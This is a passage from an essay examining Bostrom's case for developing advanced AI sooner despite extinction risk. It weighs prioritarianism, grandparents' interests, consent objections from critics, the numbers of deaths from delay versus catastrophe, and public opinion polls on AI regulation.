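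Bostrom argues that someone whose life is poor or painful can rationally accept more risk for a chance of abundance than someone who is comfortable. The maximum risk that money can justify also falls as people get richer. The people who run AI companies are rich and mostly in good health, so by this reasoning they should be unusually cautious. But Bostrom notes that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence, which probably describes the heads of AI companies better than it does the farmer in Malawi.

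### Does priority to the worst off favour speed?

Many philosophers and some economists accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. An extra year of life for a sick and poor man then counts for more than the same year for a healthy and rich one. Bostrom argues that this view strengthens the case for launching early, because the worst off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick among them can't wait for better odds.

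Bostrom argues that poor people can still expect to die sooner on average, even though poor countries have younger populations, because their youth narrows the gap in remaining years of life without closing it.

It is harder to say whether an old person is worse off than a young one, since she has fewer years left but has already had more. Bostrom rejects judging this by the years already lived. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to fifty. The ten-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it merely because he is younger. Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people around eighty can expect the shortest total lives, because they have missed most of the medical progress that the young will enjoy, and this again favours speed.

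This compares the lives people would have without AI but leaves out the lives they would have if the draw went badly. About 2 billion children would then die before the age of fifteen, and measured by total lifespan, they would be far worse off than anyone who died at eighty. A prioritarian who cares about how lives actually turn out should therefore give the bad outcome extra weight, which favours waiting. One who cares only about people's prospects beforehand can accept Bostrom's conclusion. Prioritarians disagree about which of the two matters, so the appeal to the worst off doesn't settle the timing. It also assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits, but Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would gain most.

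Bostrom adds the caveat that a grandmother may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson may want to hurry for her sake. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, but if the wishes of the old get extra weight, so does their concern for the young, which he says would favour a slight delay.

The two kinds of concern are probably not equally strong. Most grandparents would refuse treatment that endangered a grandchild, and most would be horrified if a grandchild risked death to get them a few more years. If the two do differ in this way, the grandmother's real break-even risk for a shared draw is well below the 83 percent she should accept for herself alone.

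### The patient nobody asked

Bostrom compares AI to risky surgery, but surgeons ask for the patient's consent first. In a discussion of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. Instead, a social planner decides whether and when to operate by adding up years of life. The commenter added that many people also want to live in a world they understand.

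Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure, or asked the families. The HIV patients who said they would accept almost certain death mostly wanted to save others, which is close to the opposite of risking others to save oneself.

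Bostrom answered that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but an adviser can still work out the trade-offs to help her choose. His analysis is meant to be useful whoever ought to decide. That is a fair defence of a paper that recommends no policy. He also said that the outcome would probably come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate, so the main question is how people might nudge it. The prediction is plausible, but it is also a reason to push for a better process.

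A stronger reply is that refusing the gamble imposes deaths too. The 62 million people who die each year didn't consent to a world without the cures. A supporter of faster development compared a government that halts AI research to a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. A critic answered that people distinguish causing a death from failing to prevent one. A patient's family could sue a factory whose fumes gave her cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure.

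The surgeon example is stronger than the critic allows, because a ban does stop someone who is willing to help. But it leaves out the other people in the building. If the operation had a 5 percent chance of blowing up a hospital with thousands of patients inside, most people would want someone to stop the surgeon, at least until he had moved the operation or made it safer.

Both choices lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to them, so consent alone can't decide between them, and we have to compare the number of deaths. A year's delay leads to at most 62 million deaths that cures could have prevented, and fewer if the cures would take time to arrive. A 5 percent risk of extinction leads to 400 million deaths on average. The delay therefore saves lives if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. People can also end a delay whenever they choose, whereas extinction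 is permanent. That makes waiting the better default when nobody has asked the people concerned, though it wouldn't justify waiting forever.

Another commenter on the forum objected that Bostrom's reasoning would have led any earlier generation to risk humanity for a slim chance of immortality. If every year of life counts equally, a 1 in 650 chance of success is enough to justify a 5 percent risk of death, and a king advised by alchemists might well have believed he had such odds. Everyone alive today is here because nobody had the power to act on such a belief. Modern medicine offers far better grounds for hope than alchemy did, but the example shows why a decision-maker's own confidence shouldn't be enough to justify risking other people's lives.

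### What would the public accept?

Häggström guesses, without data, that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the chance of living to 1,000, would not accept even 1 percent and would find the question absurd. One of his readers, who also had no data, replied that he would certainly accept 1 percent and would seriously consider 20.

Existing polls measure support for restricting AI, not willingness to accept a given risk of death for a reward. Time's *The British public wants stricter AI rules than its government does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, in which 87 percent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release and 60 percent wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled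 2,000 American adults later that year. Sixty-four percent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or ever, and 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

Those majorities are large enough to undermine any claim that the public has tacitly agreed to the gamble. They can't be used to work out a break-even risk, because the questions mentioned neither a probability nor a prize. Someone who wants proof of safety might mean no risk at all, or the standard she expects of an airliner. No published survey seems to have asked people whether they would accept a stated chance of extinction in return for the medical benefits of AI.

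A survey that asked for a single number would probably produce odd answers, as the HIV survey did. People would find it easier to choose between definite options, such as a launch now at a 5 percent risk or a launch in ten years at 2 percent. The researchers would need to report the answers by age, health and income, and to ask parents separately what they would accept for their children.
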